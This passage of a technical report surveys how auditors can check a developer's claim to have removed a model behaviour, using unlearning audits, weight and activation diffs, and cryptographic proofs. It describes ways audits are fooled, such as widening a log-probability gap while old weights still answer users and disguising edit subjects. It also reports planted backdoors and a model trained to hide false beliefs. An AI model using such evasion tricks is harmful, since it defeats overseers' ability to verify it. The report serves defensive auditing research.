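The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence that an edit failed, but a low value doesn't show that it succeeded. The figures are also rough. By definition, the two parts should add up to the information in the old model, which doesn't depend on the unlearning method, but in the published results for Llama they add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU.

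Both Dingeto and Goel et al. find that RMU leaves little readable knowledge, but Kaleem's experiments suggest caution about calling this removal. In Kaleem's Qwen model, a simple classifier found no more trace of the forgotten people after RMU than in a version that had never seen them. Kaleem then retrained both versions on half of the 48 people and tested them on the other half. The RMU version improved much more (AUC 0.82), so it must have kept something that the classifier could not read. NPO showed the same pattern more weakly, with an AUC of about 0.6. An auditor should therefore run more than one kind of test rather than rely on a negative result from a single classifier.

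### False alarms

A positive result can be wrong too. With white-box access, an auditor can add "soft tokens" (artificial inputs that correspond to no word) to a prompt and automatically adjust them until the model produces a chosen passage. Earlier researchers used this method to argue that supposedly unlearned information was still in a model.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran the same test on models that had never been trained on the passages. Llama 2 needed an average of 2.95 soft tokens to produce an answer about TOFU's fictional authors after training on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven different unlearning methods. The original Llama 2, which had not been trained on them, needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant. A single soft token could make a model print 150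 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400. The information came from the auditor, who had adjusted the soft tokens to produce the target text, so an auditor relying on this test would have wrongly accused a developer that had retrained its model properly.

The mismatched book passages led to the same kind of error. In both cases, the researchers discovered the error by running the test on a model they knew was clean. Kaleem adds a second control, a model that certainly still contains the facts, and trusts a test only if it distinguishes this model from the clean one. The test should also find no difference between two clean models from separate training runs.

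When an auditor looks for something rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Gulati and Wunder tested whether the change in loss between two checkpoints could reveal which individual records a developer had deleted. This change and a related white-box measure both ranked deleted records above retained ones almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.99. But if there were a hundred other records for every deleted one, only 37 to 79 per cent of the records these detectors flagged would actually have been deleted.

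Chen and colleagues suspect that tests on a model may never be enough, because training with or without a given record can produce the same weights, so the weights alone cannot prove whether the record was used.

### Testing the deletion method

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee, expressed as a number called ε (epsilon). The guarantee compares the unlearned model with a reference model trained without the deleted data. For any set S of possible outcomes,

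$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model in } S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\text{reference model in } S]$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1, the probabilities differ by at most about 10 per cent. With ε = 5, one can be 148 times the other, which is a weak promise.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test such promises with a guessing game. In one version, the auditor takes 4,500 images, adds a random half of them to the training data, trains a model, and uses the unlearning method to delete that half. The auditor then looks only at the resulting model and guesses, for 3,000 of the images, whether each was in the deleted half. Chance alone would give about 1,500 correct guesses. If ε is small, nobody can reliably do much better, so a high score over several runs shows with 95 per cent confidence that ε exceeds a certain value.

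For an image classifier, the audit's bound was 81.5 when the "unlearning" consisted only of further training on the retain set. It was 142.5 for a method whose published guarantee assumes a simple, bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have. Two methods whose guarantees did apply gave very small bounds, but these are weak evidence in their favour, because for one of them the bound stayed near zero even when the promised ε was 100,000, which is practically no guarantee. The audit can therefore disprove a guarantee but not confirm one.

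The test also takes a lot of cooperation and computing, because the auditor has to repeat the developer's training and unlearning about sixty times. Sarmasarkar and colleagues did this with a small image classifier and a small network trained on Shakespeare. The test evaluates the unlearning method rather than the released model, so a developer could still apply a sound method carelessly to the model it releases, or not apply it at all.

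### The log-probability gap

A much cheaper kind of evidence compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to the same text. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, define the gap for an answer y to a question x as

$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and y with the subscript <t stands for the tokens before token t. If the old model gave each token a probability of one half and the new one gives it one in a thousand, the gap is about 6.2. Tiwary and colleagues call a deletion "auditable" if the gap clearly separates the forget set from the retain set. They also scored eleven unlearning methods on how well they forgot, how much other ability they kept, and how little they revealed about which data somebody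 had asked to delete. None did well on all four.

Only the provider holds both models, so it computes the gap itself, and users have to trust that it used the real checkpoints and the right records. The gap is also easy to widen. For methods that leave little gap, Tiwary and colleagues add a training step that widens it until the average token in a forgotten answer is about 400 times less probable than before. A large gap therefore shows that the two models assign the text different probabilities, which a provider can arrange without removing the underlying knowledge.

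The paper's final system gives even more reason for caution. The original model drafts each answer, and the software computes the gap for that draft. If the gap is too large, the software rejects the draft and the original model generates another without the rejected words. The unlearned model serves only as a detector, and every answer is still generated by the old weights, which contain everything the user asked the provider to delete. Even so, the audit score on the largest TOFU forget set was 0.997 out of 1, averaged over the eleven methods.

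A very large drop in the probability of the correct answer can even be a sign of suppression. A model that never learned where somebody was born should not tend to rank the true city below the others. Kaleem's never-taught version of GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log probability of −9.0, but the unlearned models' averages were between −28 and −46. Part of this drop was general damage, since log probabilities also fell for people the models had never been taught about, but they fell further for the people whose facts were unlearned. Compared only with the old model, the drop would have counted as excellent evidence of deletion. Comparison with the never-taught model flagged every unlearned model in the study, including those that the classifiers had rated clean. This test requires log probabilities and a matched model that never learned the facts, but no access to weights.

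### When no retrained model exists

Most of these experiments concern records added during fine-tuning and then deleted. Dingeto's are an exception because they include questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that the models could answer from their ordinary training. An edited behaviour usually has no forget set that a developer could leave out.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that removing a behaviour is a different problem from deleting data. If a company wants its model to "forget" bomb-making, somebody has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. That is a policy decision, and no retrained model can show which choice is right. They would keep the term "machine unlearning" for deleted data and judge other edits by the developer's stated goal. They also warn against testing only the original examples.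 A model trained on unauthorised solutions to mathematics problems may stop reproducing them but keep the reasoning skill it gained from them.

Some of the tests still work for an edit like Larkfield's, even without a retrained model.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Use for an edited behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-gated audit | Losses from both checkpoints and a retrained model | The limits on side effects still apply, but the membership score and the forget-set threshold do not |
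| Concealed-information test | White-box access, candidate answers and usually the old checkpoint | Works for facts, less well for skills |
| Information decomposition | White-box access to both checkpoints | Y could be a behaviour, but Goel and colleagues tested only membership of the forget set |
| Lower bound on ε | The ability to repeat training and unlearning | None, because the definition requires a forget set |
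| Log-probability gap | Log probabilities from both checkpoints | Shows whether the change was selective, but not whether it was removal |

An auditor with Wren's February and March checkpoints could start with the log-probability gap, scoring several hundred fake alerts and several hundred genuine bank notices under both versions. If the fake alerts became far less probable and the notices hardly changed, the edit was selective. Larkfield should also supply checkpoints from before and after a routine update, so the auditor can see how much the probabilities move when nobody is trying to change this behaviour.

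To find out whether Larkfield's method can remove anything, the auditor could run a small version of Kaleem's experiment. Larkfield would teach one copy of Wren some invented facts, such as the security procedures of a fictional bank, and then use its editing method to remove them. A second copy, never taught these facts, would show the auditor what successful removal looks like. But recently taught facts may be easier to remove than an ability that draws on much of the original training, so a good result would be better evidence about the method than about Wren's fraud alerts.

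Nearly all the knowledge Wren needs to write a fake bank alert is also needed to write a genuine one, so a test for hidden knowledge would probably find it in any version of Wren that can still help a bank write to its customers. Larkfield would do better to claim that Wren now refuses to write fake alerts, and to let an auditor measure how reliably it refuses.

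## Comparing the weights before and after the edit

An auditor who has Wren's February and March checkpoints can also subtract one from the other. The difference helps check Larkfield's first two statements, that something changed and that the change was of the kind it described.

A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices, several to a layer. For each matrix W in the old checkpoint, the auditor takes the matching matrix W′ from the new one and computes

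$$\Delta W = W' - W$$

The comparison works only if the two versions have the same architecture, because otherwise the matrices have no counterparts. If every difference is zero, Larkfield did not change the weights, and the new refusals must come from something else, such as a filter or the hidden instructions.

Otherwise, the auditor looks at the size, the rank and the main directions of each difference. The usual measure of size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and comparing sizes across layers shows where the change is concentrated. The rank counts the independent patterns in the difference. It is one if every row is a multiple of the same row. The directions come from a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, which writes the difference as a sum of rank-one matrices:

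$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each v is a pattern in the matrix's input, and the matching u is what the new model adds to the output when that pattern appears. The singular value σ measures the strength of the effect.

### A small example

ROME, one of the targeted editing methods, changes a single fact by adding a rank-one matrix. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, write the edit as

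$$W' = W + u v^{\top}$$

where u is a column of numbers and vᵀ is a row. Imagine a model with three layers, each with one small matrix. The old and new matrices are identical in layers 1 and 3. In layer 2, the auditor finds

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 5 & 4 \\ 1 & 6 & 3 \\ 0 & -4 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 \\ -2 & -4 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

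Every row of the difference is a multiple of (1, 2, 2) and every column is a multiple of (2, 1, −2). The difference therefore has rank one and equals uvᵀ, where u = (2, 1, −2) and v = (1, 2, 2). Its only non-zero singular value is the length of u times the length of v, which is 3 × 3 = 9.

These two vectors show that the edit changes the layer's output for inputs that resemble v but not for unrelated inputs. For the input (1, 2, 2), the output changes from (7, 10, 8) to (25, 19, −10), a shift of nine times u. For the input (2, −1, 0), which is at right angles to v, the output is (9, −4, 4) both before and after the edit.

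Ordinary fine-tuning would leave a more diffuse difference. All three layers might change a little, with layer 2 changing by

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.2 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank three and singular values of about 0.22, 0.22 and 0.20, so no direction stands out. Matrices in real models have thousands of rows, and rounding adds a little noise when a developer saves a checkpoint. An auditor therefore looks for a few singular values far above the rest rather than an exact rank.

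A low-rank difference between the weights does not always mean a targeted edit. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that fine-tuning with the usual kind of adapter produces a low-rank difference by construction, while full fine-tuning can spread its change over many directions.

| What the developer did | Matrices that differ | Rank of each difference |
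|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions, added a filter or used steering | None | 0 |
| Edited one fact with ROME | One | 1 |
| Edited N facts together with MEMIT | A few | N |
| Fine-tuned with a rank-8 adapter | Every matrix with an adapter | At most 8 |
| Fine-tuned all the weights | Most or all | Usually high |

If Larkfield said it had fine-tuned all of Wren's weights on thousands of refusals, but the auditor found a rank-one difference in only one layer, Larkfield's description would be wrong.

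### Which facts did the developer edit?

For some methods, the difference also reveals the subject of the edit. ROME starts from a key k, the signal that represents the subject inside the layer, and from r, the change it needs to make to the layer's output for that key. It then computes

$$\Delta W = \frac{r k^{\top} C^{-1}}{k^{\top} C^{-1} k}$$

ROME limits side effects by using C, a matrix that summarises the keys found in ordinary text. This distorts the key in the rows of the weight difference, and multiplying those rows by C undoes the distortion.

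Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, use this structure to identify edited facts. For MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once, their procedure takes the rank of the difference as the number of facts, N. It multiplies the difference by C and collects the N strongest input directions in a matrix V. For each candidate subject, it then runs the old model on a neutral sentence containing the name, records the key k_c, and computes

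$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V^{\top} k_c \rVert}{\lVert k_c \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the key lies entirely within the directions that the edit used, and a score of 0 means it has no component along them. In the small example, if C is the identity matrix, a subject with the key (2, 3, 5) scores 0.97 and one with the key (4, −1, 0) scores 0.16, so the first is much more likely to be the target.

The procedure then tries different sentences about each subject, such as one about where the person lives, and looks for the one where the new model's confidence in its answer is much higher than the old model's. The old model can then supply the original answer. On Llama 3 8B, the method found more than 99 per cent of the edited subjects in a standard dataset of altered facts, and the sentences it recovered were 88 per cent semantically similar to the real ones.

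Sun and colleagues assume that the investigator knows the editing method and its settings, and has candidate lists that include the right subjects and sentences. An outsider may not have these, but a developer that wants its claim checked can provide them. If Larkfield said it had corrected 40 named facts with MEMIT, the auditor could check that the rank was 40 and that those 40 names had the highest scores. Larkfield would need to explain a different rank, such as 55.

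Sun and colleagues present their method as an attack. If a company edits somebody's phone number out of a model, someone with both the old and new checkpoints can find the number more easily than someone with only the old one, so the company has a good reason to restrict who gets both. An editor can also disguise the subjects of an edit, so if an auditor doesn't find a name in the difference between the weights, that is only weak evidence that nobody edited that subject.

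### Tracing and reversing an edit without the old checkpoint

People who download an open model may have only the edited version. Youssef and colleagues tried to recover edits from the edited weights alone.

To trace edits, researchers inserted 600 matrices edited by ROME into a model one at a time. They trained other weights in the same layer so that the model would respond to a fixed, meaningless input with the new answer that the edit had introduced. When given edited matrices that were not used in training, the four models they tested produced the right answer 91 to 99 per cent of the time. Accuracy was at least 87 per cent for kinds of fact absent from the training, but below 3 per cent for AlphaEdit, a method that makes the new answer less dominant in the weights.

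When a developer claims to have removed a fact, it matters more whether the old answer is still in the model. Youssef and colleagues reasoned that an edit strong enough to override a fact should show up in the largest singular directions of the edited matrix. They therefore deleted up to 15 of those directions and checked whether the model's next token matched the unedited model's. At the best setting for each model, this restored the original token for 94.5 per cent of 310 edits in GPT-2 XL, 80 per cent in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63 per cent in Qwen 2.5. Deleting only the largest direction worked for 87 per cent of the edits in GPT-2 XL but only 5 per cent in Llama 3. Batches of a thousand MEMIT edits were harder to reverse, with success rates between 47 and 67 per cent.

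Deleting directions also gives a rough test of whether somebody has edited a matrix at all. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 directions and counted how many different continuations GPT-J gave for the same text. The average was 2.46 with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, where the averages were 1.84 and 1.36.

### Overwritten or suppressed?

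Youssef and colleagues reversed these edits without supplying the original answers, so the edited models must still have contained those answers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for this. Holmov and colleagues looked for a single mask, a fixed set of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero, that would reverse many unrelated edits.

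For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 single-fact edits. The training rewarded masks that made the model prefer the original answer to the new one, zeroed few weights, and kept the model's other behaviour close to the original. They then tested it on 1,700 different edits involving the same ten kinds of fact.

According to the paper's summary, the mask reversed 80 per cent of the training edits and over 70 per cent of the test edits. Across ROME and MEMIT on three models, the individual results ranged from 82 to 90 per cent in training and from 68 to 82 per cent in testing. The masks zeroed between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the weights in the edited layer. An edit counted as reversed if the model preferred the old answer to the new one, even if it ranked a third answer above both. On a stricter measure, the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60 to 78 per cent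 of the test cases.

Holmov and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's signal for the answer about 35 times stronger than normal. The later attention layers, which move information between words, then gave this signal so much weight that the original fact no longer reached the output. The parts of the later layers that are supposed to store facts behaved much as before. When the researchers kept the mask in place during new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts rather than overwrite them.

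The test edits are the best evidence for this conclusion. The mask can't contain the birthplace of somebody who was not in its training set, so if the right city comes back, it was still in the model after the edit. The evidence is weaker for the 18 to 32 per cent of test edits that the mask did not reverse, and the study covers only two editing methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Larkfield's description of the edit could therefore be accurate while its claim of removal is false. An auditor might find a clean rank-one change in exactly the layer that Larkfield named, and the old behaviour might still be intact. How much this matters depends partly on who has the weights. Anyone could apply a mask to a model that they had downloaded, but Wren's users can't apply one to a model that runs on Larkfield's computers.

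### Reading the changes that fine-tuning leaves

Full fine-tuning changes so many weights that the difference is hard to interpret directly, so researchers also compare the activations and outputs of the original and fine-tuned models. They call all of these comparisons model diffing.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the old and new versions of a model on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the five positions, they averaged the difference between the two versions' middle-layer activations across the texts. They translated these averages into lists of related words, and also steered the new model by adding them to its activations to see what it would write. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the lists included words such as "culinary",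 and steering made the model respond to unrelated requests with cake recipes.

Researchers tested 33 models, each fine-tuned on narrow material such as false facts, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. An AI agent received the word lists and the steered text, and could ask both versions of each model five questions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without the lists and text did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The agent that had them got most of the details right for only 30 per cent of the models.

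Minder and colleagues warn that such test models are unrealistically easy to read. Because all the training examples share a subject, the model learns to represent it even when processing unrelated text. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

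Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got better results from diluted training by comparing outputs. For each possible next token v after a text x, they compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

where ℓ is the logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. They do this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary texts, note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and rank all tokens by how often they appear on these lists. This found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning material. It also needs no access to the weights, so a developer could allow it without handing over either checkpoint.

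Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that graders like recipes to include chocolate. A single run of Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The researchers could match these words to the beliefs because they had the full list, but an auditor without it would have had to work out why "chocolate" appeared. The results also depend on the choice of text. Spanish text, for example, produced colour words that pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish. To look for a suppressed behaviour, an auditor could swap the two models and list the tokens that became less likely, ideally using text in which the behaviour might occur.

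Until November 2026, researchers had tested the weight-based and activation-based methods on different models and scored them differently. Petrowitsch and colleagues then compared both, along with Diff Mining, on the same models. They planted five backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on, in copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One copy mentioned whales whenever the prompt contained a certain code. Each method ranked 72,558 words, and its score was the position of the highest-ranked word that named the hidden behaviour, such as "whale".

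The weight-based method takes the four strongest output directions of two matrices in each layer. A direction in the middle of the network doesn't correspond directly to words, so the method uses a "lens" to translate it. The simplest, the logit lens, treats the direction as if it were already at the end of the network. The newer J++-lens estimates how the remaining layers would transform it. For the whale model, switching from the logit lens to the J++-lens moved the highest-ranked target word from 28th to first. In 11 of 12 settings, reading the weight difference through the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten. Someone hiding a change can defeat either the weight-based methods or those based on activations and outputs. No method in the study withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor should use at least one method of each type.

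One of the study's controls shows a limit of this comparison that also applies to cases like Wren's. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. No single word names this behaviour, so the researchers looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "unethical". They also trained a control model to always refuse the same prompts. When they trained both models with adapters, the refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The comparison showed that the training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. If refusal words stood out in the difference between Wren's checkpoints, the auditor would know that Larkfield's training had something to do with refusals, but would still have to send Wren prompts to see when it refuses.

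Scoring by target words also requires knowing what the hidden behaviour is. A real auditor may not know this, but someone checking an announced edit does, because the developer has named the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that an earlier method, *Watch the Weights*, used the same kind of weight directions to identify topics that models had unlearned. Unlearning a topic resembles a claimed removal more closely than a backdoor does.

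Another approach is to train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model generate a description of its own changes in ordinary language, as Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. The descriptions were accurate in two small demonstrations, one with hidden behaviours and one with newly learned knowledge. An auditor could use such a description to decide what to test, but would need to check it like any other model output.

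### Asking for the edit as a separate step

Comparing two checkpoints can show that their weights differ, but not that the model behaves differently, because a developer can change a network's weights without changing its outputs at all. Outsiders need behavioural tests to check whether the behaviour is gone, cryptographic proof that the "February" checkpoint is genuine, and checks on the live service to confirm that it uses the March one.

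A more ordinary difficulty is that companies often include an edit in a larger release, along with months of other training. The auditor then has only the total:

$$\Delta W_{\text{total}} = \Delta W_{\text{edit}} + \Delta W_{\text{other}}$$

Without more information, no calculation can split this sum into the edit and the other training. A targeted edit may still stand out if it is strong enough. Suppose the other training changed each entry of an n × n matrix at random, by a typical amount s. The largest singular value of these changes would be about 2s√n, which is 0.13 for n = 4,096 and s = 0.001. A rank-one edit with a singular value of 0.5 would be easy to see, but one with a value of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from the random changes. Edits are harder to detect after real training, because it also produces some changes with large singular values.

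Petrowitsch and colleagues used fine-tuning data in which the backdoor made up between 20 and 50 per cent. They expect the largest directions to describe mostly the legitimate training when that share is much smaller, but have not tested how quickly their methods get worse as it shrinks. The mixing experiments by Minder and colleagues show the same problem for activations. Another of their results suggests that the order of training matters. They compared ten fine-tuned chat models with versions from before any chat training, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts. The agents still identified the false facts about as well as before, probably because the models had learned them last and separately.

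An auditor should therefore ask Larkfield to make the edit as a separate step and to save a checkpoint immediately before and after it. The difference between the two checkpoints then contains only the edit, and the auditor can compare it with Larkfield's description. Because the test models were narrowly fine-tuned, they are fairly realistic examples of an isolated edit like this, though unrealistic examples of a full release. The auditor also needs the checkpoint that Larkfield finally releases, because Cheng and colleagues found that later training can weaken an edit.

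Some fixes can't be isolated as a separate edit. When OpenAI corrected the training that had made its models tend to mention goblins, for example, it built the correction into how it trained later models. A developer may also mix ordinary data into an edit because this can limit side effects, though it makes the edit harder to interpret. In these cases, the auditor could ask for a second copy of the model, trained the same way but without the fix, and compare the two. Making this second copy is affordable for a short round of fine-tuning, but not for the full training of a large model.

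## Cryptographic proof that the edit was carried out

An auditor who compares Wren's checkpoints has to trust that Larkfield supplied the right files, and Larkfield has to trust the auditor with its weights. Cryptography can reduce both kinds of trust, but only for claims that can be written as an exact calculation, such as "We applied this procedure to these weights." It is much harder to prove that a model did not learn from particular records.

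### Why weights cannot prove their own history

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different training data can lead to the same weights. Suppose two people send a company identical documents, and it trains on only one copy. If the person who sent that copy asks for its deletion, the company can answer that training on the other copy would have produced the same model.

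The documents don't have to be identical. Training usually proceeds in small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of b records and calculates a gradient g for each one, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little way against the average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i(w_t)$$

Here η sets the size of the step. Only the average gradient affects the new weights, and many different batches have the same average. If a model has a single weight of 2.0 and η is 0.1, three records with gradients of 1, 3 and 5 have an average of 3 and move the weight to 1.7. Three records with gradients of 2, 3 and 4 also move it to 1.7. If the company was supposed to delete the record with the gradient of 5, the second batch produces the same step without that record.

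Exact matches are rare in a model with many weights, but close ones are not, because the averages of large batches all lie near the average for the whole dataset. If σ² measures how much the gradients of single records vary, the chance that a batch's average lies at least ε away from the overall average is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

so doubling the batch size halves the bound. Close is often good enough, because different hardware rounds numbers differently and anyone who replays a training step has to accept small discrepancies. In tests on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 records, Thudi and colleagues could explain single training steps without a chosen record to within about 0.000001 of the real weights.

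A company could show a plausible training log, with intermediate checkpoints, that omits a record it used in training. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the finished weights nor the checkpoints leading to them can prove that a record was absent from the training data. An outsider can audit only the claim that the company ran a particular algorithm, and that algorithm has to be designed for outside scrutiny.

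The theorem is narrower than this conclusion may suggest. It shows that almost every dataset is part of some larger one for which substitute data exist, not that every dataset has a substitute. The experiments covered individual steps in one small network, and a stricter check might have caught the substitutions. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result that exact substitution is infeasible under certain conditions, even for a company that controls the order of the data, but it leaves open how likely approximate substitution is. That open possibility is enough to defeat a proof that a record was absent, because such a proof has to exclude every other explanation.

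The argument restricts claims about a model's past much more than claims about its present behaviour. Two models with identical weights give the same probabilities for every token, however each was trained. The March checkpoint therefore determines what Wren can do today, even though nobody can try every prompt. It does not determine whether Larkfield once used a particular collection of fraud guides, or whether a statement such as "we fine-tuned Wren on 5,000 refusals" is true. Comparing the two checkpoints can rule out some procedures, but many others would fit the same difference, so Larkfield needs another way to show which one it ran.

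### Fixing the files in advance

Larkfield can start by publishing commitments to the files involved. A commitment scheme takes a file m and a random number ρ and produces a short value:

$$\mathrm{com} = \mathrm{Commit}(m;\rho)$$

The commitment scheme must be hiding, meaning nobody can learn anything about the file from the value, and binding, meaning nobody can find a second file that fits the same value. To open the commitment, the owner reveals the file and the random number, and anyone can then repeat the calculation to check the value.

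Many schemes use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a value of fixed length, often 64 characters. Changing one weight in a checkpoint produces a completely different hash. A plain hash is binding, but it hides only what other people can't guess, because anyone with a candidate file can hash it and compare. Guessing is hardly a concern with billions of weights, but someone might guess a one-sentence system prompt or a list of 40 edited names, so the owner mixes in the random number before hashing. Two commitments to the same file then look different, so a new commitment in March doesn't show that Larkfield changed anything.

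A hash tree lets the owner reveal only part of a file. The software splits the checkpoint into pieces, hashes each piece, and then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. Larkfield publishes only the root. If Wren has 1,024 matrices, Larkfield can later show an auditor one of them together with ten hashes from the tree, which are enough to recalculate the root. If the result matches the published root, the auditor knows that the matrix belongs to the committed checkpoint without having seen the other 1,023.

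A commitment published in February proves that the file existed in February and has not changed since. It doesn't prove that this was the model answering users at the time. Larkfield could also publish several commitments and choose later which one to call "the February model", unless a public register allowed only one entry for each released version. Most practical schemes are binding only as long as certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve, which matters if a commitment has to last for many years.

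### One edit, step by step

With commitments in place, a checkable edit to Wren has four steps:

1. In February, Larkfield publishes a commitment to the old weights, θ_old.
2. Before making the edit, it publishes the procedure U. This includes the code, the settings, the random seeds and a commitment to the training examples D.
3. It runs the procedure and publishes a commitment to the new weights, θ_new.
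4. It proves that the files behind these commitments satisfy θ_new = U(θ_old, D).

It matters that the developer publishes the procedure before seeing the result, because afterward it could look for a respectable procedure that happens to fit. The description also has to be complete, because nobody could check a claim like "We fine-tuned the model on refusals," which fits a huge number of possible results.

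The most direct way to carry out the fourth step is to give the files to an auditor, who checks them against the commitments and repeats the edit. This may be affordable for a short round of fine-tuning, but it reveals the weights and the examples. The two results will also differ slightly unless the auditor's hardware rounds numbers exactly as Larkfield's did, so the auditor will have to allow some tolerance. That tolerance allows the substitutions Thudi and colleagues describe.

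Larkfield will go on updating Wren after the edit, so outsiders also need a record of what happened next. A hash-chained log provides one. Each entry e describes an update, with its date, its procedure, and the commitments to the weights before and after it. The software then calculates

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the previous hash and the new entry are joined together. Because each value depends on all the earlier ones, changing the third entry changes every value from the third onwards. An outsider who has kept a recent value can tell if Larkfield later rewrites, removes or reorders an earlier entry. The commitments should also link up, with the weights after one update matching the weights before the next. If they don't match, an update is missing.

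The log only protects what Larkfield wrote in it. If Larkfield recorded "fraud ability removed" next to a checkpoint that still has the ability, the chain would preserve the false entry. Outsiders also have to trust that Larkfield logged every update and that users get the latest version. If Larkfield restored the February checkpoint without making an entry, the log would not change.

### Proving a calculation without showing the numbers

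A zero-knowledge proof lets Larkfield carry out the fourth step without giving anyone the weights. In such a proof, one party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that a statement about secret data is true. An honest prover can always convince an honest verifier, but a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The verifier learns nothing about the secret data except that the statement is true.

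The proof can also be much cheaper to check than the calculation is to repeat, because a few random tests can replace a long comparison. The rank-one edit in the earlier three-by-three example shows the idea. Larkfield claims that W′ = W + uvᵀ, with u = (2, 1, −2) and v = (1, 2, 2). Instead of comparing all nine entries, a verifier can pick a random x and check whether

$$W'x = Wx + u\,(v \cdot x)$$

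For x = (3, 1, 4), the left side is (42, 21, −8). On the right, Wx is (16, 8, 18) and v · x is 13, so the right side is also (42, 21, −8). If any entry of W′ were wrong, the two sides would very probably differ for a random x. Real proof systems combine many such tests, draw x from an enormous range, and run the tests on committed values that the verifier never sees.

With such a proof, Larkfield could show the public that it made a rank-one change to one named layer and changed nothing else, without releasing either checkpoint. Outsiders therefore could not compare the checkpoints to identify the edited facts.

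The difficulty is that these proofs take a lot of computation. The prover has to express the calculation as an arithmetic circuit, which consists of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Matrix multiplication is easy to express this way. Many other operations inside a language model are harder, and training repeats all of them at every step. What researchers can prove about a model therefore depends on how much of the calculation they include.

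### Proofs that deleted records stay deleted

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for a developer to prove the whole history of a model's training data. After each update, the developer publishes commitments to the model, the current training records and the deleted records. It then proves that it changed the model by running the agreed function, that no deleted record is among the training records, and that the list of deleted records has only grown. Anyone who asked for a deletion also gets a short proof that their record is on that list. Together, these proofs stop the developer from secretly adding the record back later.

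The agreed function can be full retraining, "amnesiac" unlearning, or an update that raises the model's loss on the deleted records. In amnesiac unlearning, the company stores how much each record changed the weights during training and later subtracts those changes. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested all three on a linear regression with 100 records, deleting ten. Proving the deletion took 4 minutes 58 seconds for retraining, 2 minutes 18 seconds for amnesiac unlearning and 53 seconds for raising the loss. For a neural network with only four hidden neurons, a proof of training took 24 minutes.

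The guarantee applies to a record with a particular identifier. If the same text is added again under another user's name, the system treats it as a new record. The proofs also don't show that the company uses the latest model to answer its users.

Wang and colleagues prove retraining differently. The company keeps the original dataset and multiplies each item by a secret 0 or 1, so items marked 0 have no effect on the new model. An item set to 0 stays at 0 in later rounds. Outsiders can check that the company followed these rules but can't see which items it removed, or how many.

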